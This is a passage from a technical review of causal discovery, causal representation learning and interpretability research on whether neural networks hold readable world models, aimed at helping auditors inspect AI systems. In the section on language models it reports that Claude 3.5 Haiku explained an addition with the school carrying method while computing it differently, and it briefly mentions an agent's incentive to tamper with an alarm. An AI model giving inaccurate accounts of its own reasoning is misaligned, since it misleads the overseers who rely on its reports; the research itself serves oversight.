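The number of possible graphs also grows quickly with the number of variables. With three labelled variables, each of the three pairs can have an arrow one way, an arrow the other way or no arrow. That makes 27 combinations, and removing the two that form a cycle leaves 25 graphs. With ten variables there are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs, and a computer that scored a billion a second would take more than 130 years to score them all.

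*Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (2013) counts about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ equivalence classes on ten variables, so a class has fewer than four members on average, and over a quarter of the classes have only one. These figures cover all possible graphs, most of which are dense. According to *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (2025), the classes become very large for random graphs with few arrows, the kind people find easiest to read. The ambiguity is worse without causal sufficiency, because a typical graph that allows for hidden common causes has exponentially many equivalents, and these differ even in which variables an arrow joins.

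### How discovery algorithms perform

Causal discovery algorithms avoid trying every graph. PC, one of the oldest, removes the link between two variables when a statistical test finds them independent. GIES adds, removes and reverses arrows to improve a score. NOTEARS gives every possible arrow a numerical strength and adjusts all the strengths gradually, under a constraint that rules out cycles. On simulated data, NOTEARS and a related method called GOLEM recovered graphs very close to the true ones. Reisach and colleagues traced this accuracy to an artifact of the simulations, in which variables later in the causal order tended to have higher variance.

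Researchers usually simulate data by computing each variable as the sum of its causes' effects plus noise, so variance tends to increase from cause to effect. Reisach and colleagues define varsortability as the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. It averaged more than 0.94 in their simulations, where 0.5 would be chance.

NOTEARS looks for the graph with the smallest squared error, which favours arrows from low-variance variables to high-variance ones. For example, if a cause A has variance 1 and its effect B equals 1.5A plus noise of variance 1, then B has variance 3.25. The graph A → B has a total error of 1 + 1 = 2, and B → A has 3.25 + 0.31 = 3.56, so NOTEARS chooses the correct graph. Recording A in millimetres instead of centimetres raises its variance to 100. The totals become 101 and about 34, so NOTEARS chooses the reversed graph,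 even though A still causes B.

Reisach and colleagues then wrote a deliberately simple method that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. It matched NOTEARS and GOLEM on the raw data. When they rescaled every variable to variance 1, NOTEARS and GOLEM recovered neither the true graph nor its equivalence class. This criticism doesn't apply to PC, which doesn't use the scale of the data. In a real dataset on protein signalling, varsortability was only 0.57, so sorting by variance would be of little use there. Rescaled data can still contain clues to causal direction. In simulated chains of causes, correlations between neighbours tend to get stronger further along the chain, which indicates the direction more often than chance.

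Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a much broader test in *CausalArena*. It has 1,000 randomly generated causal models with 10 to 100 variables, 100 models of practical processes such as hospital care and water supply, and 100 models built around scientific formulas. They gave 18 methods 1,000 rows of data from each model and scored the arrows with F1, which combines the share of drawn arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found, and is 1 for a perfect graph. As a control, they put the variables in a random order and regressed each on the earlier ones.

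| Method, observational data only | Random models | Practical processes | Scientific formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-order control | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| NOTEARS | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| GIES | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

NOTEARS did no better than the control on this measure, although it made far fewer errors in total because the control draws too many arrows. FoundCause, which scored highest, is a neural network that learned to infer graphs from many example datasets. One of the practical models describes a home during wildfire smoke, with 20 variables and 26 arrows. With an F1 of 0.63 and equal numbers of false and missing arrows, an algorithm would draw 26 arrows for this model, about 16 of them correct and ten false, and would miss ten real ones. One of the missing arrows might be the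 one from a portable air filter to indoor smoke, in which case the graph would leave out something the household could do about the smoke.

More data would not fix this. In a separate test on models with 30 variables, FoundCause scored 0.43 with 100 rows of data, 0.64 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 10,000. Replacing a fifth of the observations with data from interventions modestly improved some methods' scores but not others'.

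The ranking changed completely on 13 real datasets. FoundCause fell to 0.21, and the best method, another pretrained network called CDFM, reached 0.39. The reference graphs for these datasets came from experts or earlier experiments, so some apparent errors may be mistakes in the graphs themselves. But a drop this large also suggests that FoundCause may have learned what simulated data look like. *FoundCause* (2026) reports training the network only on synthetic causal models. Li and colleagues warn about overlap between training and test models, but when they tested pretrained methods on kinds of causal model outside the methods' documented training, their lead shrank only modestly.

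The algorithms do better than guessing, at least on simulated data. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) reports a method that outperforms random graphs with the same number of arrows by a wide margin. An auditor could use a learned graph as a list of suggestions to check. Relying on a missing arrow, as in the test for whether an agent has an incentive to tamper with an alarm, would be much riskier.

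### Learning the variables as well

All of these algorithms start with a table whose columns are already meaningful variables. A robot's camera supplies pixels, and nobody would draw an arrow from one pixel to another. Causal representation learning tries to recover both the hidden variables and the arrows between them. If z stands for the hidden variables and g for the unknown process that turns them into an image, the learner sees only

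$$x = g(z)$$

Without further information, the variables cannot be recovered when g can be any nonlinear function, because many different sets of variables could have produced the same images. Even with good information, some ambiguity always remains. Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, explain that the order of the variables is arbitrary because nobody observes them directly, and their scale is arbitrary because a change in g can undo any rescaling. Theorems therefore guarantee recovery only "up to" certain changes, and these matter a great deal to anyone trying to read a variable.

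| Recovery up to | What a learned variable might be | What the reader has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Pressure, in slot 3 or slot 7 | Which slot |
| Rescaling | −2 × pressure | The units, and which direction is up |
| Any invertible change to each variable | Pressure cubed | A whole conversion curve |
| Rotation | 0.6 × pressure + 0.8 × temperature | Which combination of slots gives pressure |
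| Mixing with parents | Alarm + 0.5 × pressure | How much of each cause to subtract |

After permutation or rescaling, each learned variable still corresponds to one real variable, so an engineer could change the pressure alone and see which number moved. Rotation does more damage because it blends variables, as in the learned model that stored only the sum and difference of pressure and temperature. If only pressure affects the alarm, the graph must still have an arrow from each blend to the alarm, so an auditor can't see from it that temperature doesn't matter. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes a further case, in which the learner recovers only blocks of variables. An auditor might then know that a block of two numbers contains pressure and temperature without being able to separate them.

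Most of the strong results require interventions on the hidden variables. A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its causes, and a soft one changes how it responds to them. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz et al., 2023) assumes that the causes act linearly with normally distributed noise, but allows g, the function that maps the hidden variables to the data, to be nonlinear. Under these assumptions, a hard intervention on each variable is enough to recover the graph, and the variables up to permutation and rescaling. Soft interventions are not enough to recover the variables or the full graph. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) drops the assumption about how causes act, but requires two hard interventions per variable.

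When the mixing is linear, weaker information can still recover part of the causal model. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) cites a result that recovers each variable mixed with its parents, and the graph only up to its transitive closure. An auditor would learn that season is upstream of slippery pavement, but not whether it acts directly. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (2023) shows that soft interventions can reveal the full graph if the causes act nonlinearly, although the variables remain partly mixed.

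The practical difficulty is that researchers have to intervene on variables before knowing what they are. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) gives at least one intervention on every hidden variable as a minimum requirement for recovering the variables up to permutation and rescaling in this setting. A laboratory might manage this for a small machine, but researchers cannot intervene on every variable in an economy, and they should not rupture a vessel to study it. Text adds another problem, because such methods generally need each state of the hidden variables to produce a different observation, and a sentence like "the pavement is wet" fits many states of the weather and the plumbing.

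*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tests the theory on a box containing a coloured light, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. Five settings determine what the camera sees: the brightness of red, green and blue, and the angles of the two filters. The researchers controlled all five, so they knew the true values. They also confirmed that an ordinary network trained with labels could read the settings from the images, so the images contained the necessary information.

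Gamella and colleagues gave the method by Buchholz and colleagues 60,000 images, including 10,000 from an intervention on each setting. It scored 0.285, where 1 is perfect recovery. Its learned graphs needed 7.6 corrections on average, for only five variables, and each of its five runs produced a very different graph. On simulated images of the same box it scored 0.891. The main difference between the real and simulated images was noise from the flickering light and the sensors, which the theory assumes is absent. A method from another family could not separate the two filter angles, even though one of its inputs came from a sensor that measured one angle almost perfectly. Gamella and colleagues conclude that none of the three approaches they tested recovered the settings consistently, and that most failed on the simulated data too. The box is much simpler than any scene a robot would face,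 so these failures are more informative than a success would have been.

### Which ambiguities matter for decisions

Kori and Russo argue that one should ask separately what the data can determine about each part of a world model. In their account, the hidden state as a whole is recoverable up to an affine change, meaning that its numbers may be mixed, stretched and shifted. Under stronger assumptions, the numbers may only be reordered, rescaled and shifted. Objects are recoverable up to a swap of slots, though the properties within one object, such as position and speed, may still be mixed. The causal graph is recoverable up to Markov equivalence.

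When one part of the model changes in a permitted way, the other parts have to change to match. Swapping the slots for the robot's red and blue blocks is harmless only if the predictions, actions and goal are swapped too. If an engineer copies in a goal from another training run that refers to "the block in slot 1", the robot may push the wrong block. The whole model could therefore lead to a bad decision even if each part is correct up to its own permitted changes.

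Kori and Russo note that graphs in the same Markov equivalence class can imply different effects of actions. Relabelling the variables can't remove this difference. For example, X → Y and Y → X imply different effects of do(X = 2). An auditor can therefore use swapped and rescaled variables once somebody has decoded them, but can't rely on a graph chosen arbitrarily from the class. Kori and Russo's paper combines existing theorems with conditions they propose for fitting the parts together, and it reports no experiments.

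### What LeJEPA recovers

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves a theorem about neural world models trained with LeJEPA, a joint-embedding method. The encoder receives pairs of related views, such as two nearby frames of a video. Training pulls the two representations together and prevents collapse by keeping the overall distribution of representations Gaussian.

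The theorem assumes that the hidden variables are independent and normally distributed, and that each one drifts between the two views according to

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\text{noise}$$

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. The best possible encoder then produces exactly Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection. This holds however nonlinear the process that turned the variables into images.

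The proof works by showing that every distortion has a cost. One can split each output of the encoder into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares w₁, w₂, w₃ that add up to 1. The correlation between the two views is then

$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \dots$$

With ρ = 0.9, a purely linear output has a correlation of 0.9, and one that is 80% linear and 20% quadratic has 0.882. Training maximises the correlation, so it favours the linear output. A second theorem shows that, among worlds with independent variables, additive noise and statistics that stay the same over time, only the normal distribution has this guarantee.

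This is an impressive result for a method that needs neither labels nor interventions. But the theorem assumes that the variables are independent, so there are no causal arrows between them. Each variable depends only on its own past, so the theorem doesn't cover a world in which rain wets the pavement. Klindt and colleagues leave actions and causal graphs to later work. Causal representation learning allows arrows between variables, but usually needs interventions to find them.

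Klindt and colleagues prove that the remaining rotation doesn't change the plan if the cost function is unaffected by rotation, as the distance to a target state is. Rotation does affect a limit on pressure, because the limit applies to one particular direction in the space of variables, and somebody has to find that direction before planning with the limit. A linear probe can find it exactly if the theorem's conditions hold, but the probe needs examples in which the pressure is known.

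In simulations that met the assumptions, linear recovery worked with up to 4,096 variables. R², the share of variation that a linear fit explains, stayed above 0.999 once the training batches were large enough. The encoder's architecture was matched to the process that scrambled the variables. A harder test used images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. R² reached 0.95 when the arm's positions followed a normal distribution.

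They then trained the encoder on recordings of the arm pursuing goals under a trained controller. The joint angles now explained at most half of the variation in the representation. Predicting the joint angles from the representation, as a probe would, worked better. With views eight frames apart, R² was 0.80 for the shoulder and 0.78 for the wrist. With consecutive frames, it was 0.71 for the shoulder and −0.03 for the wrist, which is no better than guessing the average. An auditor could therefore get a rough reading of the arm's position with views eight frames apart, but no linear reading of the wrist with consecutive frames.

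The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because the goal-directed data broke several assumptions at once. The positions weren't normally distributed, and the two joints moved at different rates. The researchers also scored every encoder on normally distributed positions, so the goal-directed one was tested on data unlike its training data. They recommend training on exploration that resembles a random walk. That may suit a simulated arm, but no plant would vary its pressure at random to make a model easier to read, and a plant's logs come from operators who were trying to keep the pressure in a safe range.

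The encoder's size can also limit how much is recovered. When the world had eight variables and the encoder had fewer outputs, the encoder kept about as many variables' worth of information as it had outputs and lost the rest. Klindt and colleagues don't know what determines which information it keeps, and the lost information could include facts that matter for safety.

### Explicit arrows with neural mechanisms

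A model can also combine the two forms, with explicit arrows between named variables and a neural network that computes each variable from its parents. Two of the methods Li and colleagues tested, NOTEARS-MLP and SDCD, learn such models. The flexibility of neural networks helped NOTEARS-MLP on the random models, where it scored 0.35 against 0.28 for the linear version. On the practical and scientific models, both versions scored around 0.2.

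The arrows in such a model stay readable because each network receives only its variable's parents as inputs. An auditor can still trace paths, replace one mechanism at a time and compute the effect of an intervention, as with the pressure vessel, but the auditor can no longer see how the parents combine.

One of the scientific models used by Li and colleagues shows what an auditor loses. It converts the air pressure measured at a weather station into the pressure at sea level:

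$$\text{sea-level pressure} = p\,\exp\!\left(\frac{g\,z}{R\,T}\right)$$

Here p is the measured pressure, z the station's height, g gravity, T the air temperature and R a constant. A reader can see that the correction grows with height and shrinks as the air gets warmer, and can check the units. A network fitted to the same data would have arrows from the same four variables and might predict just as well. But the reader would have to try inputs to discover how the correction changes with height and temperature, and could not be sure that the pattern held for a station higher than any in the data.

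Trying every combination of inputs is practical when a variable has few parents. If each parent has ten values, three parents give 1,000 combinations, which a computer can tabulate quickly, but thirty parents give 10³⁰. A graph with few arrows into each variable therefore makes its networks easier to examine, even though nobody can read their weights.

Flexible mechanisms also weaken the evidence for which way the arrows point. In the die example, the direction was recoverable only because the noise had to be added independently. A network that can use noise without restriction can also generate the roll from Y. For Y = 1 it outputs a roll of 1, and for Y = 4 it uses the noise to choose between 3 and 4. This reversed model fits perfectly. To learn directions from observation, the modeller has to restrict how the networks use noise, and the diagram doesn't show that restriction.

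## What causal structure has been found inside neural networks

A neural world model that wasn't given a causal graph may still have learned causal structure in training, but researchers have to find it afterwards. The evidence comes partly from theorems about what a capable agent must have learned and partly from experiments on particular networks. Researchers use "world model" both for a network that tracks the state of its world, such as which pieces are where on a board, and for one that represents what causes what. Much more of the evidence is for the first kind.

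### When a network counts as having a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that experiments can test. Part of a network turns the input into activations z, and the rest turns z into an output. The network contains a world model if a simple function g, usually a linear probe, can read from z a simplified description m of the world that produced the input. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the input might be a camera picture and m the robot's position on a floor plan. The function has to be simple because a complicated one could work out the position by itself, so its success would reveal little about the network.

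This definition alone lets in some trivial cases, so they add further terms:

| Term | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function can read m directly from the input |
| Emergent | No simple function can read m from the output, so the task didn't simply ask for it |
| Causal | m determines some aspect of the output |
| Causally complete | m determines the whole output |
| Local | The description holds only for some situations |

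Finding the locations of cities in a language model with a probe is not enough to meet the "learned" condition. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of geography, so the network may not have computed the locations itself.

A network that OpenAI trained on Amazon reviews in 2017 illustrates the "causal" condition. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was positive or negative. When the researchers fixed that neuron at one value the network wrote positive text, and when they fixed it at another it wrote negative text. The neuron controls the sentiment but not the next letter, so this world model is causal without being causally complete. Completeness requires that

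$$f_2(z) = \varphi_2(g(z))$$

where f₂ is the rest of the network and φ₂ is some function of the description alone. An auditor who had such a description could predict everything the network did from m. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think this may be possible for small networks that do clock arithmetic, but they doubt that anyone will find a complete world model inside ChatGPT. For general-purpose systems they expect local world models at most.

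"Causal" in this scheme refers to causes inside the network. The description m can be a plain list of facts, such as "pressure high, alarm silent", with no causal links between them, and the definition does not cover the effects of actions, which are left to later work. A network could therefore meet even the completeness condition without representing what would happen if somebody silenced the alarm.

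### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it can cope with a large enough range of changes to it. The proof reconstructs the model from the agent's choices.

The pressure vessel can show how this works. Suppose a forecaster has to say "rupture" or "no rupture" without seeing any instruments, and scores a point for being right. Before each forecast, somebody tells it how the plant has changed. With probability q a saboteur bursts the vessel, and otherwise a technician sets either the pressure or the alarm to a stated value. The best forecaster switches to "rupture" once the total chance passes 50%. If p is the chance of a rupture without sabotage, the switch comes where

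$$q + (1-q)\,p = 0.5$$

so anyone who sees where the forecaster switches can calculate p.

| What the technician sets | Chance of rupture without sabotage | Value of q at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure low | 0.1% | 49.95% |
| Pressure high | 20% | 37.5% |
| Alarm silent | 2.09% | 48.9% |
| Alarm sounding | 2.09% | 48.9% |

The switching point moves with the pressure but not with the alarm, so the forecaster's choices imply that pressure affects ruptures and the alarm does not. A forecaster that relied on the plant's logs would assign a 13.4% chance of rupture whenever the alarm sounded, even if a technician had set it off. It would switch at 42.3% instead of 48.9%, and just above 42.3% its forecasts would be right 13 percentage points less often than the best ones. A forecaster that treats the alarm as a cause therefore can't forecast well under every change.

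The theorem extends this to almost any set of variables. If an agent makes the best choice under every such change and every mixture of changes, its choices determine the graph and the probabilities for all the variables that influence its score. In the example, the agent's choices don't determine the arrow from pressure to alarm, because the alarm doesn't influence the score. If the agent scores slightly below the best possible, its choices determine an approximate model. When this shortfall, called regret, is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it, and the graph may lack weak arrows. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose well under these changes.

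The 2024 theorem assumes that the variables include all common causes, that the agent knows what has changed, and that the best choice depends on the environment. "Almost any" leaves out finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of an outcome but not its average. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, which is true of a forecaster but not of a robot. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do affect their environment.

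The most demanding assumption is that the agent copes with changes to every variable, including ones it never observes. Good performance under ordinary conditions implies far less. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that knows treatment A succeeds 40% of the time and treatment B 60%. Some patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. The paper constructs two causal models that agree on everything observed before the second drug but give different success rates after it. The rates are 20% for A and 80% for B in one model, and 80% for A and 40% for B in the other. Someone who has observed the AI only under the old conditions cannot tell which model describes it, or which treatment it would now choose.

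### What an agent with long-range goals must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study an agent that can pursue many goals in a single, unchanging environment. The environment has a finite number of states. The agent always observes the current state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth n is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent's failure rate is δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

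The proof again works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a valve sticks on 20% of attempts to open it. The agent can commit either to making 100 attempts of which at most k stick, or to making 100 attempts of which more than k stick. A good agent picks the likelier option, and it changes its pick when k is close to 20. By varying k for each state, action and next state, a researcher can estimate every transition probability P, meaning the chance that the action leads from the one state to the other. The error in each estimate is at most

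$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an agent handles goals 101 sub-goals deep with a failure rate of 10%, the error in the estimated probability of a transition that happens half the time is at most 7.5 percentage points. For a transition with a true probability of 0.1%, the bound is 0.47 percentage points, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard and still be badly wrong about how often a rare rupture happens. To guarantee an error of at most a tenth of that transition's probability, the agent would have to handle goals about 222,000 sub-goals deep at the same failure rate.

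In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained an agent on random experience. It failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. They still recovered a model that was accurate on average, and the average error shrank as the agent learned to handle deeper goals. The theorem requires goals with more than one step. An agent that cares only about the next state needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover even partial information about the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices.

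The recovered model predicts what follows each action, but it doesn't show which variables within a state affect which. Suppose each state records both the pressure and the alarm. An agent can plan perfectly with a table of transitions between whole states, but that table is generally compatible with either pressure affecting the alarm or the alarm affecting pressure. If the agent also had to cope with people tampering with the alarm, it would need to know the direction of causation. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

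*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) weakens the assumptions by allowing the agent to choose at random and requiring it to perform well only on average over the test goals. The recovered probabilities then approximate those of interventions, provided that choosing an action amounts to setting it from outside. As in the sprinkler example, even exact probabilities of this kind don't determine counterfactuals.

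Nayebi proves that when the agent observes only part of the state, it needs a memory that distinguishes histories with clearly different futures. This is weaker than recovering the transition probabilities, since different hidden worlds can produce the same observations. He also points out that no theorem can guarantee that an agent distinguishes two states, such as a ruptured vessel and an intact one, if its goals never test the difference.

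### Why recoverable does not mean readable

To recover a causal model from an agent with Richens and Everitt's procedure, an experimenter must specify the environment's variables in advance, because the procedure involves describing changes in those variables to the agent. The agent's choices then determine the model's arrows and probabilities. If the agent divides up the world in a way that no person has thought of, the procedure won't reveal those concepts. Their theorem therefore doesn't support the word "interpretable" in the conclusion they draw for safety, that people can always extract "an interpretable causal model" from a sufficiently capable and robust controller.

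The model recovered by Richens and colleagues is a table with one probability for each state, action and next state, and it has no arrows between variables. The table had 2,000 entries in their small test. A plant described by just 30 yes-or-no variables has over a billion states, so its table would have more than 10¹⁸ entries for each action. An auditor could look up any single entry, but couldn't read the table the way they would read a diagram with 30 labelled nodes.

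The theorems also don't establish where the model sits in the network or whether the network uses it. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. A lookup table that listed the best action for every goal would satisfy the theorem, because one could work out the transition probabilities from the listed actions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would not count such a table as a world model. They describe a program that plays back stored positions for tic-tac-toe, and say it is unhelpful to call this a model of the game.

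In practice, an auditor has to know that the agent meets the performance standard. For the 2024 theorem, this means comparing the agent's choices with the best possible ones under changes to every variable. An auditor who could do that would already know what each change does, and could draw the causal diagram without the agent. The procedure is more useful if good performance on tested changes is a reason to trust the agent on untested ones, but then the auditor is relying on that extrapolation rather than the theorem.

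Working from behaviour has the advantage of requiring no access to the network's weights. But researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it holds causal structure in a form that people can inspect.

### A board inside a network

The best-known case is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues presented in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). In the board game Othello, a player places a disc and flips any lines of opposing discs it traps. The researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from randomly generated legal games. The lists contained only the names of squares, with no board or rules. The model learned to name a legal next move almost every time.

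They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got about a fifth of the squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. A slightly more powerful nonlinear probe got fewer than 2% wrong. To check that the network used this information, they edited its activations until the probe's output matched a different board, for example one with a disc flipped. The network's predicted legal moves changed to fit the edited board, differing from the correct list by 0.12 moves on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Richens and Everitt note that this worked even for boards outside the training distribution.

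The earlier linear probes failed because of the labels they were trained on. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that a linear probe works very well if it is trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so a convenient way to represent each square is relative to the player about to move. The same activation then stands for a black disc when black is to move and a white disc when white is to move. A linear probe for "black" would have to combine the square with whose turn it is, and no linear function can do that. The researchers could also edit the network's representation of the board by adding a vector to its activations.

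The Othello network is a small, solved case of ontology mismatch. The structure was always there, but it looked complicated to researchers who assumed the wrong concepts. Because the rules of Othello were already known, researchers could check any proposed reading against the true board. For a network that models a cell or an economy, a failed probe could mean either that the network lacks the information or that nobody has tried the right concept.

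Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say that later, careful investigations found the network using various brittle heuristics alongside its internal board. A 2024 LessWrong post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argued that the network computes even the board from many separate rules, each of which works for a small region and a particular pattern of moves. The board can therefore be readable at one layer even if the process that produces it is untidy.

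Othello-GPT is strong evidence that a network can represent a state and use it, but weaker evidence about causes. The edits showed that the network links the current board to the current legal moves, which is a rule of the game rather than an effect that unfolds over time. They did not test whether the network would flip the right discs on the edited board after another move. That would test more directly whether the network represents what a move does.

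### Good predictions from incoherent models

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that the Manhattan navigation model's share of successful routes fell from nearly 100% to 67% when they closed 1% of the streets. They argue more broadly that a network can make nearly perfect predictions without a consistent set of underlying states.

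Their tests check whether the network treats equivalent situations as equivalent. If two routes reach the same junction and the passenger's destination is the same, a network with a coherent map will accept the same continuations after either route. It will also distinguish routes that end at different junctions. The navigation models often failed these tests, even though almost every turn they proposed was legal. The researchers reconstructed the street map implied by one model's directions and found streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over others.

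The same study found that a model trained on random Othello games was coherent by these tests, but one trained on real championship games was not. Random games cover a much wider range of positions. This fits the theorems, by which a world model can be inferred from success across many varied tasks, not from accuracy on familiar ones.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions accurately, then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational forces on them. It predicted the forces badly, and the formula that best fitted its predictions looked nothing like Newton's law and changed with the sample of solar systems. Kepler could also predict orbits without knowing about gravitational force. But Newton's law can be used to work out what would happen if a star lost half its mass, which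 can't be done from a description of the usual orbits.

Fine-tuning shows what a network readily learns next, which depends on the new task as well as on what the network had already learned. The network might hold information about forces that fine-tuning fails to reveal. The result is therefore better evidence that the network wasn't applying Newton's law generally than that it contained nothing resembling the law.

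In another Othello test from the same study, researchers trained models on new tasks and found that the models tended to treat different boards as the same if those boards allowed the same next moves. One would expect this from training on next moves alone, and people worry about the same loss of information in MuZero.

### What a language model does and what it reports

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, also traced computations in a much larger language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, some of its features, which are recurring patterns in its activations, estimated the rough size of the answer. Others computed the answer's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. These two computations ran in parallel and combined to give 95. When researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school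 method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

An auditor who relied on the model's explanation would have misunderstood how it computed the answer, although the answer was right. The model probably learned that explanation from the many descriptions of addition in its training data. This is a reason to look inside a network as well as ask it questions. A reporter trained on human judgements might similarly learn to say what people expect.

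It is also a clear example of causal structure that exists in the network but not in the world, since the number 36 doesn't cause 95. Another example from Anthropic's work is a model that had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found that the model used features for Texas to reach the answer "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The edit shows that the model uses the state to find the capital, but Texas doesn't cause Austin in the way that rain causes wet pavement.

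The tracing also has limits. Anthropic used a simplified substitute for parts of the network, and said its diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried. A separate problem is how closely such a substitute must match the original before anyone should accept the diagram.

Wes Gurnee and colleagues reported in July 2026 that they could read and edit concepts that a language model had not voiced. This matters for safety because these concepts may include a fact an auditor wants to know, such as that a camera feed is false. But finding concepts doesn't reveal a causal model that connects them. If "alarm" and "rupture" are both active, the model might represent the alarm as a cause of the rupture, as a sign of it, or as a word that often appears nearby. An edit to "alarm" that changes what the model says about "rupture" doesn't show which of these is right, as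 with slippery pavement and rain. Failing to find a concept also doesn't show that the model lacks it, as the linear probes for black and white discs demonstrated.

### Models trained on video and action

Language models are easier to investigate in one respect, because their inputs and outputs are words. A researcher who finds an unfamiliar feature can read the text that activates it and the text it makes more likely. The activations of world models trained on video or control have no such link to words. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) describes this problem for V-JEPA 2, a joint-embedding video model from Meta. A researcher can confirm that the model does well on a task without being able to identify the physical concepts it encodes, and the model produces no images to check.

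Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *One Lens, Many Worlds*, point out that most software for inspecting activations assumes a language model built from transformer layers. It can't represent an agent's actions, the steps of an environment or an imagined future. Researchers therefore rewrite their analyses for each new world model, which makes the results hard to compare. Their software, WorldModelLens, describes every world model by four required operations: encoding an observation, moving to the next state, providing a starting state and sampling. Rewards, decoders and action choices are optional.

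One of its functions could help with causal questions by replaying a recorded episode, overwriting a chosen activation at a chosen step and having the model predict what follows. For the pressure vessel, a researcher could change the activations that represent the alarm and see whether the model predicts more ruptures. If nobody acts on the alarm, the edit shouldn't change a causally correct model's rupture predictions. The researcher would still have to make sure that the edit acted as an intervention on the alarm and not as new evidence about the pressure.

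Challagundla and colleagues have not yet run a test like this. WorldModelLens is early-stage software, and their one detailed demonstration uses I-JEPA, which predicts missing patches of still images. I-JEPA has no actions, so the demonstration doesn't test the features that distinguish world models. They compared two rankings of how much each visible patch mattered for a prediction. One used how much attention the network gave each patch, and the other used integrated gradients, a method that adds up how sensitive the prediction is to each patch. The rankings agreed weakly in one of the predictor's four layers, and their correlation was indistinguishable from zero in the other three. They infer that the most-attended patches are often not the ones that matter causally. That is plausible, but integrated gradients only estimates what matters, so the disagreement doesn't show which ranking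 is wrong.

More is known about models of simple video games. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) studied two models trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS is a transformer that predicts a sequence of discrete tokens, and DIAMOND generates frames by diffusion, gradually removing noise from an image. In both, linear probes could read the positions of objects and the score. Zhang reports that nonlinear probes did only slightly better, so this information is stored in a fairly direct form. As with Othello-GPT, the probes show that the models track the state of the game. But reading the ball's current position from a model doesn't show that the model represents the paddle as what makes the ball bounce.

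*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of physics in large video models. It covers three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, which learns by filling in hidden parts of a video. The researchers asked, among other things, whether the networks work like the physics engines in video games, which store a few quantities for each object, such as its position and velocity, and reuse them for every calculation. If the networks did the same, an auditor might be able to find and read those quantities.

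Researchers tested whether probes on the layers of V-JEPA 2 could identify which of two videos showed something impossible, such as an object vanishing or a cube turning into a cone. Accuracy was close to chance in the early layers, then rose sharply from around 50% to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network. It declined towards the final layers, so an auditor who examined only the network's final representation would miss some of the information available in earlier layers.

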